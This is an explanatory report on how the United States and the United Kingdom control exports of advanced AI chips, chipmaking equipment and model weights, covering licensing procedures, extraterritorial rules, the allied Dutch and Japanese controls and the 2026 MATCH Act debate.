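# Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Models: How the United Kingdom and the United States Coordinate

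## How the two countries decide what may be exported

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to keep those chips out of China. Since June 2026 it has used the same body of law to cut off access to particular AI models. The United Kingdom has its own export controls, but it depends on American chips and models and has no vote on the American rules that govern who gets them. Any influence it has depends first on who makes the decisions in each capital and under what law.

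### List, end use and recipient

The permission takes the form of an export licence. An American licence covers only the items, uses and parties that the applicant described, so a company cannot obtain one for a university and then use it to ship to an arms maker. Governments have three ways of deciding which exports need a licence, and they usually combine them.

A list control depends on what the item is. The government publishes technical descriptions, and an exporter whose product fits one of them needs a licence for the destinations concerned, whoever the buyer is. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item, and it can apply to items that are on no list. The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls these "catch-all" controls. They are meant to keep unlisted goods from weapons of mass destruction programmes and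 from military users in embargoed countries. A recipient control depends on who the buyer is. The main American example is the Entity List, a published register of organisations to which exporters may not send specified items without a licence. Britain restricts exports to named recipients largely through sanctions, which rest on a separate statute.

A control list is predictable, but a manufacturer can design a product that falls just outside its description. An end-use control is harder to design around, but it works only if the exporter knows, or can find out, what the buyer will do with the product. American chip policy ran into this problem. From 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and runs controls on dual-use exports, restricted supplies to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Companies replied that they could not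 tell which factories those were and asked the government to name them. In December 2024, alongside its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), BIS named more of them by adding them to the Entity List, which turned the end-use control, in part, into a recipient control.

The American and British lists look alike because both start from texts that groups of governments negotiate. For AI hardware the relevant group is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree lists of conventional arms and dual-use items by consensus and apply them through national law. It succeeded COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their embargoes on the Soviet bloc from 1949. Wassenaar is looser than COCOM, and its members have no authority to block one another's transactions (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control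 System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). Each member decides alone whether to license a given sale, and may add items to its own national list. Britain has recently done so for quantum and chip technology, since a single objection can hold up a new entry on the common list.

### Chips, machines, model weights and remote access

An AI export control can apply to chips, the machines that make them, computing rented over the internet, or AI models, and a rule about one may leave the others unaffected. *Beyond Chips*, an overview from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, traces how American policy began with chips and spread to the others in that order, reaching AI models in 2026.

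Chips came first. The main entry for them on the American control list has the number 3A090. BIS created it in October 2022 and replaced its central paragraph a year later with two simpler ones, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The measure at the heart of the entry is total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of calculations a chip can do in a second with the length of the numbers involved:

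TPP = 2 × (multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiply-accumulate steps, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Engineers count each step as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. TPP is therefore the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length. The H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). A TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to bring a chip under the entry.

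Multiplying by bit length makes it hard to change the score by quoting a different precision. The H100 performs about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and 1,980 × 8 gives the same score of about 15,800. However, TPP leaves out memory. Nvidia's later H200 has the same processing power and therefore the same score as the H100, but it has more and faster memory, which helps considerably in running large models. BIS addressed memory separately in a December 2024 rule, which added certain high-bandwidth memory to the control list on the ground that advanced AI models need the capacity and speed.

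The second target of the controls is chipmaking equipment. The US Bureau of Industry and Security said it controls the machines because a country that cannot buy advanced chips can try to make them. By late 2024, it saw Chinese firms reacting to the restrictions by building new factories and paying domestic suppliers to develop equipment. In response, it extended the controls to more types of machine and to foreign-made machines containing chips that nobody could produce without American technology. The United States has needed allied governments most in controlling equipment, because several of the important manufacturers are Dutch or Japanese.

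The third object is model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, and because they are a computer file, downloading them can be an export. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created control entry 4E091, which covered the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. American export controls generally do not apply to software that anyone may obtain and share freely. The next administration withdrew the policy that included this entry, but the provisions on weights stayed in the regulations for longer.

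Remote access involves no transfer of hardware or weights. A company in Shanghai can rent time on processors in a third country and train a model there without bringing any chips into China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this in November 2026, and its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the change as bringing remote use into line with the existing controls on physical shipment. The rule controls the end use of the chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if the data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under a US arms embargo, which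 includes China.

British practice on remote services is more relaxed, at least for software. Global Sanctions' *Introduction to Export Controls*, a practitioners' guide written with the law firm Fieldfisher, advises that letting a customer abroad use software through the cloud does not generally count as an export, as long as the customer does not receive an executable program. Emailing the customer a controlled program, or letting them download it from abroad, does count.

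### An application in Washington

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for the American system. Earlier export-control laws had expiry dates, and Congress let them lapse so often that presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force for most of the 24 years from 1994. The 2018 Act has no expiry date. It gives the President broad authority over dual-use exports, and BIS exercises that authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR contain the control list, the licensing policy for each destination and the application procedure.

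Suppose an American supplier wants to send a rack of H200s to a locally owned data centre in Malaysia, one of five countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added to the chip licence requirement in November 2026. The supplier files its application electronically, and BIS registers it. As the text stood in March 2026, *Part 750*, the chapter of the EAR on processing licences, gave BIS nine days to take a first step. BIS can ask for missing information, return the application because the sale needs no licence, approve it, announce that it intends to refuse it, or refer it to other departments.

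The departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, though they can tell BIS that they do not need to see certain types. Defense looks mainly at items controlled for national security and regional stability, and Energy at nuclear proliferation. State covers the widest range, from missile technology to crime control and sanctions. A department has ten days to point out gaps in the file and thirty to recommend approval or refusal. To recommend refusal, it must cite both the statute and the regulation that justify it. A department that gives no properly reasoned recommendation within the thirty days counts as having no objection.

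When the departments disagree, the case climbs a ladder. After each decision a dissenting department has five days to take it one rung higher.

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary selects, after considering the departments' views | 14 days after the deadline for recommendations |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries from the same departments, by majority vote | 11 days from the appeal |
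| Export Administration Review Board | The secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, by majority vote | 11 days from the appeal |
| President | The President alone | No limit |

Commerce has more power at the lower levels of the process than at the higher ones. At the first level, a Commerce appointee can overrule the other departments, and a department that objects must get a senior presidential appointee to sign an appeal within five days. The Commerce Secretary chairs the Review Board but has only one of its four votes. The whole process is supposed to finish, or reach the President, within 90 calendar days of registration.

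An application can take longer than that limit because several kinds of delay don't count toward it, two of which involve foreign governments. BIS may hold an application while the State Department seeks another government's assurance about how the buyer will use the goods. It may also hold one to consult other governments, if a bilateral arrangement or a multilateral regime makes consultation a condition of approval. The timetable doesn't provide for consulting an ally without such an arrangement, though that ally can still contact the State Department, which has a vote on the application.

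If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must notify the applicant within five days of deciding. The notice must give the legal basis, the reasons as far as security allows, and any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS reverses its decision, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal formally. On appeal, the applicant can argue foreign availability, which means that buyers can readily get a comparable product in sufficient quantity from a non-American source. In that case, refusing the licence achieves little and an American company loses the sale.

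Changes to the rules themselves follow a different process from single applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often issues chip controls as "interim final rules", which take effect before it has addressed public comments. The December 2024 rule took effect on 2 December, was published in the Federal Register on 5 December and stayed open for comment until the end of January. An ally that gives its views as comments is therefore responding to a rule that already binds its companies. BIS does not always draft the rules itself. In announcing the November 2026 rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text.

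An "is informed" letter is faster still and requires no change to the published rules. BIS uses it to tell one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. For goods made abroad, only two named senior officials, or people acting at their direction, may give such notice under the regulations. An official can give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days. BIS sent its first such letter about AI models in June 2026. Britain has a similar power. An exporter there must apply for a licence once the authorities have informed it of concerns about an end use, even if the item is on no list.

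Under the EAR, a company can make an export without sending anything abroad. If an AI company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign researcher on its staff, even in its own office, American law treats this as a deemed export to the country of the researcher's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The Congressional Research Service reported that BIS reviewed 1,320 licence applications for deemed exports in 2019, about 4 per cent of all the applications it received, and that about 44 per cent of these deemed export applications concerned Chinese nationals.

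### An application in London

Britain controls exports under the Export Control Act 2002, the Export Control Order 2008 and a 2009 European Union regulation on dual-use items that it kept after leaving the EU. Northern Ireland still follows the EU's current version. A British exporter needs a licence if its product is on the military list or one of the dual-use lists, or if an end-use control applies.

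A British manufacturer that wants to send a listed piece of semiconductor equipment to the same Malaysian customer applies to the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), which brings together staff from the Department for Business and Trade, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and the Ministry of Defence. Exporters usually apply for a standard individual export licence, which covers a specified quantity of goods for one named customer. Officials from the business department sort the cases, and an intelligence team runs additional checks. A technical unit then confirms whether the equipment meets the description on the list. The licensing unit consults the advisory departments only after that.

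The Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence are the principal advisers. The Foreign Office considers the destination's human rights record, any sanctions or treaty obligations, the risk to regional peace, and whether the goods might end up with someone else. It can ask British embassies for information and also draws on non-governmental organisations and credible press reports. The Ministry of Defence considers whether anyone could use the goods against British or allied forces. The National Cyber Security Centre also advises on sensitive computer and communications technology.

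Both principal departments test each case against the eight Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, which cover, in order, Britain's international obligations, repression and breaches of humanitarian law, peace inside the destination country, peace in its region, the security of Britain and its allies, the buyer country's international conduct, diversion to an undesirable user, and the recipient's economic capacity. The fifth matters most for relations with Washington because it makes harm to an ally's security a ground for refusing a British licence. American concerns about a sale can therefore enter a British decision as a matter of written policy. American officials can also weigh British concerns, because the EAR procedure covers foreign policy in general, but the regulation on processing licences contains no equivalent test that mentions allies.

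If an adviser recommends refusal, the departments meet, but they do not vote or send the case through a series of committees. The Secretary of State for Business and Trade decides whether to grant or refuse the licence, and is also responsible for the legal framework, including what goes on the lists. A refused applicant can appeal. In 2025 ECJU received 91 appeals and finalised 91, and the refusal stood in 87.

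The caseload gives an idea of how often the system says no. ECJU received 14,849 applications for standard individual licences in 2025, and its decisions that year, some of them on older applications, came to 15,010:

| Outcome of standard individual applications, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Licence issued | 10,414 |
| No licence needed | 2,865 |
| Withdrawn or stopped | 1,226 |
| Refused | 501 |
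| Revoked after issue | 4 |

Nearly a fifth of the decisions were that no licence was required. Refusals are rare, but the raw figure understates the deterrent effect, because companies that expect a refusal may never apply or may withdraw. British licensing is in large part an attempt to predict where goods will go after the first buyer has them. When refusing licences, officials cited the risk of diversion 437 times, the military end-use control on unlisted goods 194 times and the security of Britain and its allies 113 times, often giving more than one reason for a single refusal.

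The Congressional Research Service's figures on deemed exports imply that BIS handled roughly 33,000 applications in 2019, about twice the British number. ECJU aims to finish 70 per cent of cases within 20 working days and 99 per cent within 60, but these are targets, not a binding limit like the American 90 days. It missed both in 2025. On the new digital platform, which handled most cases, it finished 53 per cent within 20 days and 91 per cent within 60. The UK Government attributed the delays to a growing number of complex cases, including closer checks on emerging and dual-use technology, and to the strain of running old and new computer systems side by side. ECJU has met the 60-day target in only two years since 2013.

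### How far American law reaches

The two systems differ much more in territorial reach than in the administrative machinery described so far. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Part 734, which defines the scope of the EAR, covers every item in the United States, American-origin items anywhere in the world, and many other items that have never been in the country.

A British company might design an AI chip with a TPP of 6,000, have a Taiwanese factory manufacture it in Taiwan, and sell the chips to a locally owned data centre in Malaysia. Three rules determine whether the sale needs American permission.

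The first is the re-export rule, under which sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another can need a licence, just as the original export did. The rule would apply if the British company had bought Nvidia chips for its London data centre and later sold them to Malaysia. It does not by itself cover the new chip, which is not of American origin.

Under the second rule, a foreign product becomes subject to the EAR if controlled American parts or software make up more than a set share of its value. The share is 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few embargoed ones such as Iran. If the British company mounts its chip on a board worth £10,000, with £2,000 of controlled American components, the American share is 20 per cent, so this rule would apply to exports of the board to Iran but not to Malaysia. For some products, any controlled American content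 is enough.

The third rule, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how a product was made rather than what is inside it. This makes it much harder to escape than a content rule, which a company can get round by buying its parts elsewhere. BIS has written about ten versions, each for a particular combination of product, destination, user or use. The version for advanced computing applies to a chip that fits the 3A090 description if the chip is the direct product of specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR, such as certain chip-design programs. It also applies if the chip comes from a factory in which any major component, meaning equipment essential to production or testing, is itself the direct product of specified American technology or software. A Dutch or Japanese machine counts if it was built with the relevant American technology.

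The British chip almost certainly meets one of these tests and probably both. Chip designers everywhere use American software, and BIS introduced the rule in 2022 because foreign manufacturers of advanced chips rely on American software, technology or tools. As of April 2026, the rule applied to chips bound for anywhere in the world.

Whether a sale subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on the destination. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule requires one for advanced chips going to Country Group D:5, to two other groups that BIS lists over national security and missile concerns, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Shipments to those five named countries are exempt if the customer has its headquarters in the United States. The Malaysian buyer in the example does not, so the Taiwanese factory or the British designer must apply to BIS, and the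 application goes through the same nine-day and thirty-day periods and the same committees as any other. The November rule would not have required a licence if the customer had been in London.

American rules also presume that certain advanced chips shipped by a foundry are data-centre chips under 3A090 unless someone shows otherwise. For designers that BIS does not count as "approved" or "authorized", the November rule narrowed the ways to rebut this presumption. A British chip designer's standing with BIS may therefore affect how readily a Taiwanese foundry will do business with it.

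If a foreign company ignores these rules, BIS can issue an order cutting off its dealings in American items. A chip factory that lost its American machines, spare parts and software would not stay at the leading edge for long. Since December 2024 the EAR has stated expressly that a software key, the code that unlocks or renews a program, falls under the same control as the program. If BIS imposes a new licence requirement on a design tool or one of its users, renewing an existing subscription can therefore also require a licence.

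A rule similar to the one on deemed exports applies outside the United States. If a laboratory in London holds controlled American source code and shows it to a colleague from a third country, this counts under the EAR as a re-export to that colleague's country. There are exceptions for employers that screen their staff, including one specifically for British organisations that follow an exchange of notes between the two governments about access to American arms technology.

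British law has nothing comparable to the content rule or the foreign direct product rule, and no general requirement to get the British government's permission before re-exporting a British product. In the example, ECJU's main opportunity to intervene comes when the company sends its design files to Taiwan. That is an export of technology, and it needs a British licence if the technology is on a British list. Once the factory has the files, the finished chips travel from Taiwan to Malaysia outside British jurisdiction.

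British controls on activity abroad mostly depend on who is acting. A person in Britain, or a British person overseas, may need a licence to broker certain deals between two foreign countries. The requirement covers military goods and items for prohibited end uses, which would not normally include a commercial sale of AI chips. ECJU issued 121 such individual licences in 2025. Britain also controls transfers of software or technology by its nationals abroad when the purpose is a weapon of mass destruction. It controls transfers inside the United Kingdom only for that same purpose, a rule similar to the American deemed export rule but narrower. For everything else, Britain judges the risk of re-export beforehand and refuses the licence if the risk is too high, which helps explain why diversion is the main reason for refusal.

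Britain could in principle pass a direct product rule of its own, but it would probably not achieve much. The American rule is effective because practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, and British technology is not used nearly as widely in chip manufacturing. A British exporter may need two licences for one shipment, since complying with one country's law is no defence under the other's.

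US export rules take an ally's own controls into account in at least one case. BIS normally claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made equipment that will be used to produce advanced chips if it contains any controlled American content. It drops that stricter claim if the country from which the equipment is first exported has put it on its own control list. A note in the regulation lists the two governments that have done so, Japan in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024.

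## The 2022 chip controls and the allies asked to join them

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. Japanese and Dutch companies could still sell China much of the equipment that American companies no longer could. After imposing its own controls, Washington asked Japan and the Netherlands to add this chipmaking equipment to their control lists, and both agreed.

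### The American rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later said that, besides the entry for high-performance chips, the rule created entries for computers containing them and for certain equipment essential to making advanced chips. BIS also added two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers, and widened an older version aimed at companies on the Entity List.

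The controls also required "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain chips in China, even where no American product was involved. This covered Americans working for foreign companies. Within days, ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

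BIS justified the controls on military and human rights grounds. It judged that China could use the chips to modernise its forces, to improve the calculations behind weapons design and testing, and to run mass surveillance. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had described a broader goal a few weeks earlier. He said that in some technologies the United States should keep as large a lead as possible, instead of trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead as it had before.

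Washington had little hope of a multilateral agreement because Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and could block additions to its control list. American officials could negotiate directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments, but they imposed the controls before those talks had produced anything. One official acknowledged to reporters at the launch that the controls would lose their effect over time if other countries did not join. American chip-equipment makers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research lost Chinese orders immediately, while their foreign competitors could keep selling under their own countries' laws.

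### The revision of October 2023

Nvidia found a gap in the chip controls within weeks. The first version required a licence only for chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both criteria, so the company cut the data rate to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. The A800 had the same processing speed as the A100, with a TPP of 4,992 (312 trillion 16-bit operations a second × 16).

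In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-rate test, so that performance alone could bring a chip under control. It also added a second measure, to stop companies from replacing one large chip with several small ones that each stayed under the limit:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area counts only the parts of the chip made with advanced transistors. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 is well below 4,800, but if it measures 300 square millimetres, its density is about 6.7. That is above BIS's limit of 5.92 for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more, so the chip falls under the same control as a much larger one.

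The revision also extended the licence requirement for advanced chips beyond China and the other arms-embargoed countries to two more of the US government's country groups, which include several Gulf and Central Asian states. This was meant to stop China from obtaining the chips through intermediaries. By December 2024, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China also needed an American licence to receive these chips anywhere, including at a data centre in London.

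On the same day, BIS issued a companion rule that controlled more types of chipmaking equipment. By then it had partners on equipment controls, although they had not agreed to everything it wanted.

### What the Netherlands and Japan adopted

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest layers of the most advanced chips. It has never shipped one to China, because the Dutch government has not given it a licence. The negotiation was therefore mostly about the previous generation, immersion machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. ASML dominates that market too, and the only other supplier is Nikon of Japan. A factory can use these machines to make chips well within the range that Washington wanted to keep from China, by exposing the same layer several times.

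Japan's importance is spread over more companies. Tokyo Electron makes most of the world's coater-developers, which apply a light-sensitive film to a silicon wafer and develop it after exposure. Other Japanese companies are strong in cleaning equipment and in tools for inspecting the masks that carry the circuit pattern. A Chinese factory that lost only its American suppliers could have turned to Japanese ones for many production steps.

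The United States wanted Japan and the Netherlands to match its restrictions on equipment for advanced Chinese chip factories. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but published no text, and each ally then acted under its own law.

Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, told parliament in March 2023 that the government would control the most advanced immersion lithography machines. The regulation took effect on 1 September and also covered some equipment for depositing thin layers of material. The government relied on a provision of the EU's dual-use regulation that lets a member state control items for public security reasons even if they are not on the common European list. Japan amended an ordinance under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act to add 23 types of equipment from 23 July. The Japanese list was broader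 than the Dutch one and included equipment for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography.

Neither measure named China. Both governments presented their controls as applying to a technology regardless of destination, which made them easier to defend in Beijing and let each government make its own licensing decisions. The controls also did not go as far as the American position. The Dutch regulation left out two older immersion lithography machines, the 1970i and 1980i, which Chinese factories could also use to make fairly advanced chips. Neither country barred its companies from maintaining machines that Chinese customers already owned, and lithography machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software.

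The delay between the American rule and the allied ones gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, according to the company's quarterly results. Some of that increase came from a backlog of orders for less advanced equipment rather than stockpiling, but the increase helps explain why American officials lost patience with a staggered approach.

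In October 2023, BIS itself brought the two older Dutch models under its rule on equipment with any controlled American content. It released them after the Dutch government added both to its own control list in September 2024. ASML announced that it would apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for those licences. The Netherlands thus regained the right to make the licensing decisions by adopting a control that the United States had already imposed.

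### British companies under two sets of rules

Britain took no part in the January 2023 understanding on equipment and had little to contribute to it. It has capable suppliers, including Oxford Instruments and the vacuum-pump maker Edwards, but none dominates its market as ASML does. Britain expanded the chip technology entries on its national control list in 2024. Until then, the 2022 controls affected Britain mainly through two companies that design chips and outsource manufacturing.

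Arm, based in Cambridge, licenses processor designs to companies that build their own chips. In December 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Arm would not sell its fastest server designs, the Neoverse V series, to Chinese customers such as Alibaba, because it had concluded that the American and British governments would refuse export licences. Chinese customers could still buy the less powerful N series. The newspaper attributed the expected refusals to performance limits that both countries had taken from the Wassenaar lists. Those limits were older than the October 2022 rule, whose new entry for AI chips was aimed at a different kind of processor.

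Both American and British rules applied because Arm designs processor cores in Austin, Texas, as well as in Britain. Arm confirmed in the prospectus for its 2023 stock-market listing that its most powerful Neoverse designs needed a licence under both sets of rules before it could deliver them to China. According to the newspaper, the licence requirement led to an outright halt because Arm expected to be refused a licence, not because it had been refused one.

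Graphcore, a Bristol company, designed AI processors that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made for it. In November 2023 Graphcore confirmed that it was ending sales in China and dismissing most of its staff there, and it blamed the new American export rules. British law had no equivalent control on AI processors at the time.

Graphcore's published specifications explain why it left China in 2023 rather than 2022. Its Bow processor performed 350 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a TPP of 5,600, which exceeded the first rule's performance threshold. But that rule covered only chips that also exchanged data with other processors at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and the Bow's rate was 320. The Bow came under control when BIS dropped the data-rate test. Although the chip was made in Taiwan, the United States had jurisdiction over it through the foreign direct product rule.

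Graphcore could have applied to the US Bureau of Industry and Security for export licences, but its prospects were poor. Under the bureau's policy as of December 2024, officials presumed they would refuse licences for data-centre chips that powerful going to China. Graphcore was also short of money, having reported revenue of $2.7 million for 2022 and a loss of more than $200 million. American law closed the Chinese market to Graphcore, but a richer company might have kept more of its Chinese staff and waited. SoftBank, the Japanese group that also controls Arm, bought Graphcore in 2024.

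### The December 2024 rule and the countries it exempted

By late 2024 BIS had concluded that its equipment controls still had gaps. Chinese companies of concern had kept buying machines made outside the United States, many of which relied on American technology in their design or in the chips inside them. In response, BIS added two more versions of the foreign direct product rule in December. One covered specified advanced machines going to Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. The other covered a wider range of equipment, but only for transactions involving certain chip factories and toolmakers, most of them Chinese, which BIS marked with a footnote on the Entity List.

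Under these rules, a machine can be subject to American law because it contains a single chip from a factory that uses American tools. BIS found such tools so common in chip factories that it told exporters to presume any integrated circuit had been made with them. A Dutch or Japanese manufacturer could therefore remove every American component from a machine and still fall under the rule because of an ordinary controller chip.

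The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then exempted the countries most affected. A supplement to the regulations lists 33 countries whose companies generally do not need an American licence under the new rules, including the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Japan, most EU members, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. BIS said it exempted them because their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes, such as Wassenaar, and "have the authority to control key SME [semiconductor manufacturing equipment] items of concern".

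The test is thus whether a government could impose such controls, even if it has not done so. A separate exemption covers countries that have adopted equivalent controls, and for that one BIS requires both a matching control list entry and the same licensing policy. Britain did not have to meet those requirements, but it did not receive special treatment, since Bulgaria and Iceland are exempt on the same terms. South Korea belongs to Wassenaar but is not on the list, so membership alone does not explain which countries are exempt. BIS said only that American security and foreign policy interests had informed its approach.

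The exemption does not cover a company in Britain whose ultimate parent is in China. A British company also still needs an American licence to ship one newly controlled category of equipment to a footnoted factory from a plant in, say, Malaysia. The exemption covers only equipment, so a British designer of AI chips in Graphcore's position gains nothing from it. Because the exemption is a regulation, a later administration can withdraw it, or Congress can order its withdrawal.

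### The MATCH Act

A bill now before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, could do that. It was introduced in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's legislative tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The original version would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and named five Chinese chip companies in the statute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It gave allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls.

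ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains the deadline as a reaction to Washington's earlier practice of adopting stricter controls and then letting the Netherlands and Japan follow in their own time. Many in Congress think the two countries have had enough time.

A revised text that Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, offered in committee shows in detail how the pressure would work. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) has a longer timetable than the original:

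| Days after enactment | What American agencies must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Begin asking allied supplier countries to adopt matching controls |
| 90 | Identify "key chokepoint" equipment and the factories of concern |
| 120 | Report to Congress on the talks |
| 240 | Certify that every allied supplier has matching controls, or name those that do not and extend American controls to them |
| 300 | The same, if the Commerce Secretary uses the single extension allowed |

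Matching controls would restrict chokepoint equipment for the whole of China, set a presumption of refusal for sales to the named factories, and require a licence to service machines there. The last two cover much of what the Dutch and Japanese did not agree to in 2023. For the extension, the Commerce Secretary would need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy secretaries and evidence that the ally was already taking concrete steps.

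If an ally did not comply, the Commerce Department would have to assert jurisdiction over its equipment, either directly or through the American components inside. The text suggests several ways to do this, including removing the exemptions that allied suppliers now have. BIS would also write to the foreign manufacturers' chief executives about their obligations and the penalties. An ally that later adopted the full set of controls could have the American ones lifted, but the agencies would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own.

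Whether any of this applies to Britain depends on a list of key chokepoint equipment that the agencies have not yet drawn up. The text defines an allied supplier country as one that produces such equipment. The agencies would draw up the list in their first 90 days, and would have to consider components such as optics, lasers and radio-frequency power generators as well as complete machines. A narrow list centred on lithography would probably exclude Britain, but a broad one could include British suppliers and put the 2024 exemption in question.

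The Dutch government has opposed the Act since at least June. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the current trade minister, told parliament in November that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policy and that his priority was to get the Act out of the annual defence bill, according to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to become law than a standalone bill. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Britain had no seat at that meeting because it is not in the EU.

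The lobbying has so far not kept the MATCH Act out of the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the bill on 3 December. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the Act too broad and suggested that it might be delayed until 2027. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, described a delay as welcome in the Netherlands. But the text of the defence bill that a senior House Republican released on 8 December included a version of the Act.

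Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, quote Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying that this version is softer than the original. He thinks it would still bar the use of American technology in exports to China of several critical tools that companies can sell there now. As of 9 December, the House had not voted, though it could that week, and the Act was not law. Sjoerdsma had gone to Washington to argue against it. *Ministers én premier Rob Jetten naar Amerika om 'ASML-wet' tegen te houden* (2026), a report by the Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag, said that the prime minister, Rob Jetten, was making the trip too.

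### Pressing allies, and how they might respond

The case for pressing allies is the foreign availability argument applied to a whole industry, plus the point that foreign competitors who make the sales can spend the revenue on research. The office of Senator Kim, a sponsor of the Senate bill, presents the Act as a way to hold American and allied companies to the same rules, with a deadline that gives American diplomats leverage.

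The Netherlands and Japan have controlled advanced chipmaking equipment since 2023, but some supporters overstate the gap between their rules and Washington's. The Vandenberg Coalition's *STATEMENT*, an endorsement from a conservative foreign policy group, says Dutch and Japanese companies are free to sell and service tools because their countries lack matching restrictions. The remaining differences are still substantial and concern older machines, servicing and how strictly each government treats particular factories. BIS's 2024 finding that Chinese companies kept buying foreign machines is good evidence of these differences. The history since 2022 also suggests that pressure gets results, since the Dutch controlled the 1970i and 1980i only after Washington had claimed jurisdiction over them.

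Allied governments object first to how the controls are decided. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that the EU was ready to coordinate more closely on an equal footing. The controls also threaten large sales. IO+ put China's share of ASML's revenue at about a fifth, and its earlier report, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The American toolmakers who would benefit from equal treatment have already lost much of their Chinese business, so the new costs would fall mainly on the Dutch and Japanese, and on German suppliers such as the optics company Zeiss.

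Another objection is that if American parts bring American jurisdiction, foreign companies have a reason to buy their parts elsewhere over time, and each company that does so weakens the next American control. Something similar happened with satellites. After Congress put commercial satellites under arms export rules in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it advertised as free of parts subject to those rules, and American suppliers lost business. Congress loosened the restriction in a defence bill more than a decade later.

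Chipmaking equipment would be harder to redesign. ASML develops and builds the light sources for its machines largely in San Diego, through an American company it bought in 2013. Even without American parts, a machine would still fall under the December 2024 rule if its chips came from a factory that uses American tools. Equipment makers are therefore unlikely to free their most advanced machines from American controls quickly. They could more plausibly do so for simpler equipment, and over ten years or more. China is working hardest to build a supply chain without American tools. If the Act speeds up that effort, ASML and Tokyo Electron could lose their Chinese customers to Chinese competitors, and Washington would lose the dependence that makes its controls work.

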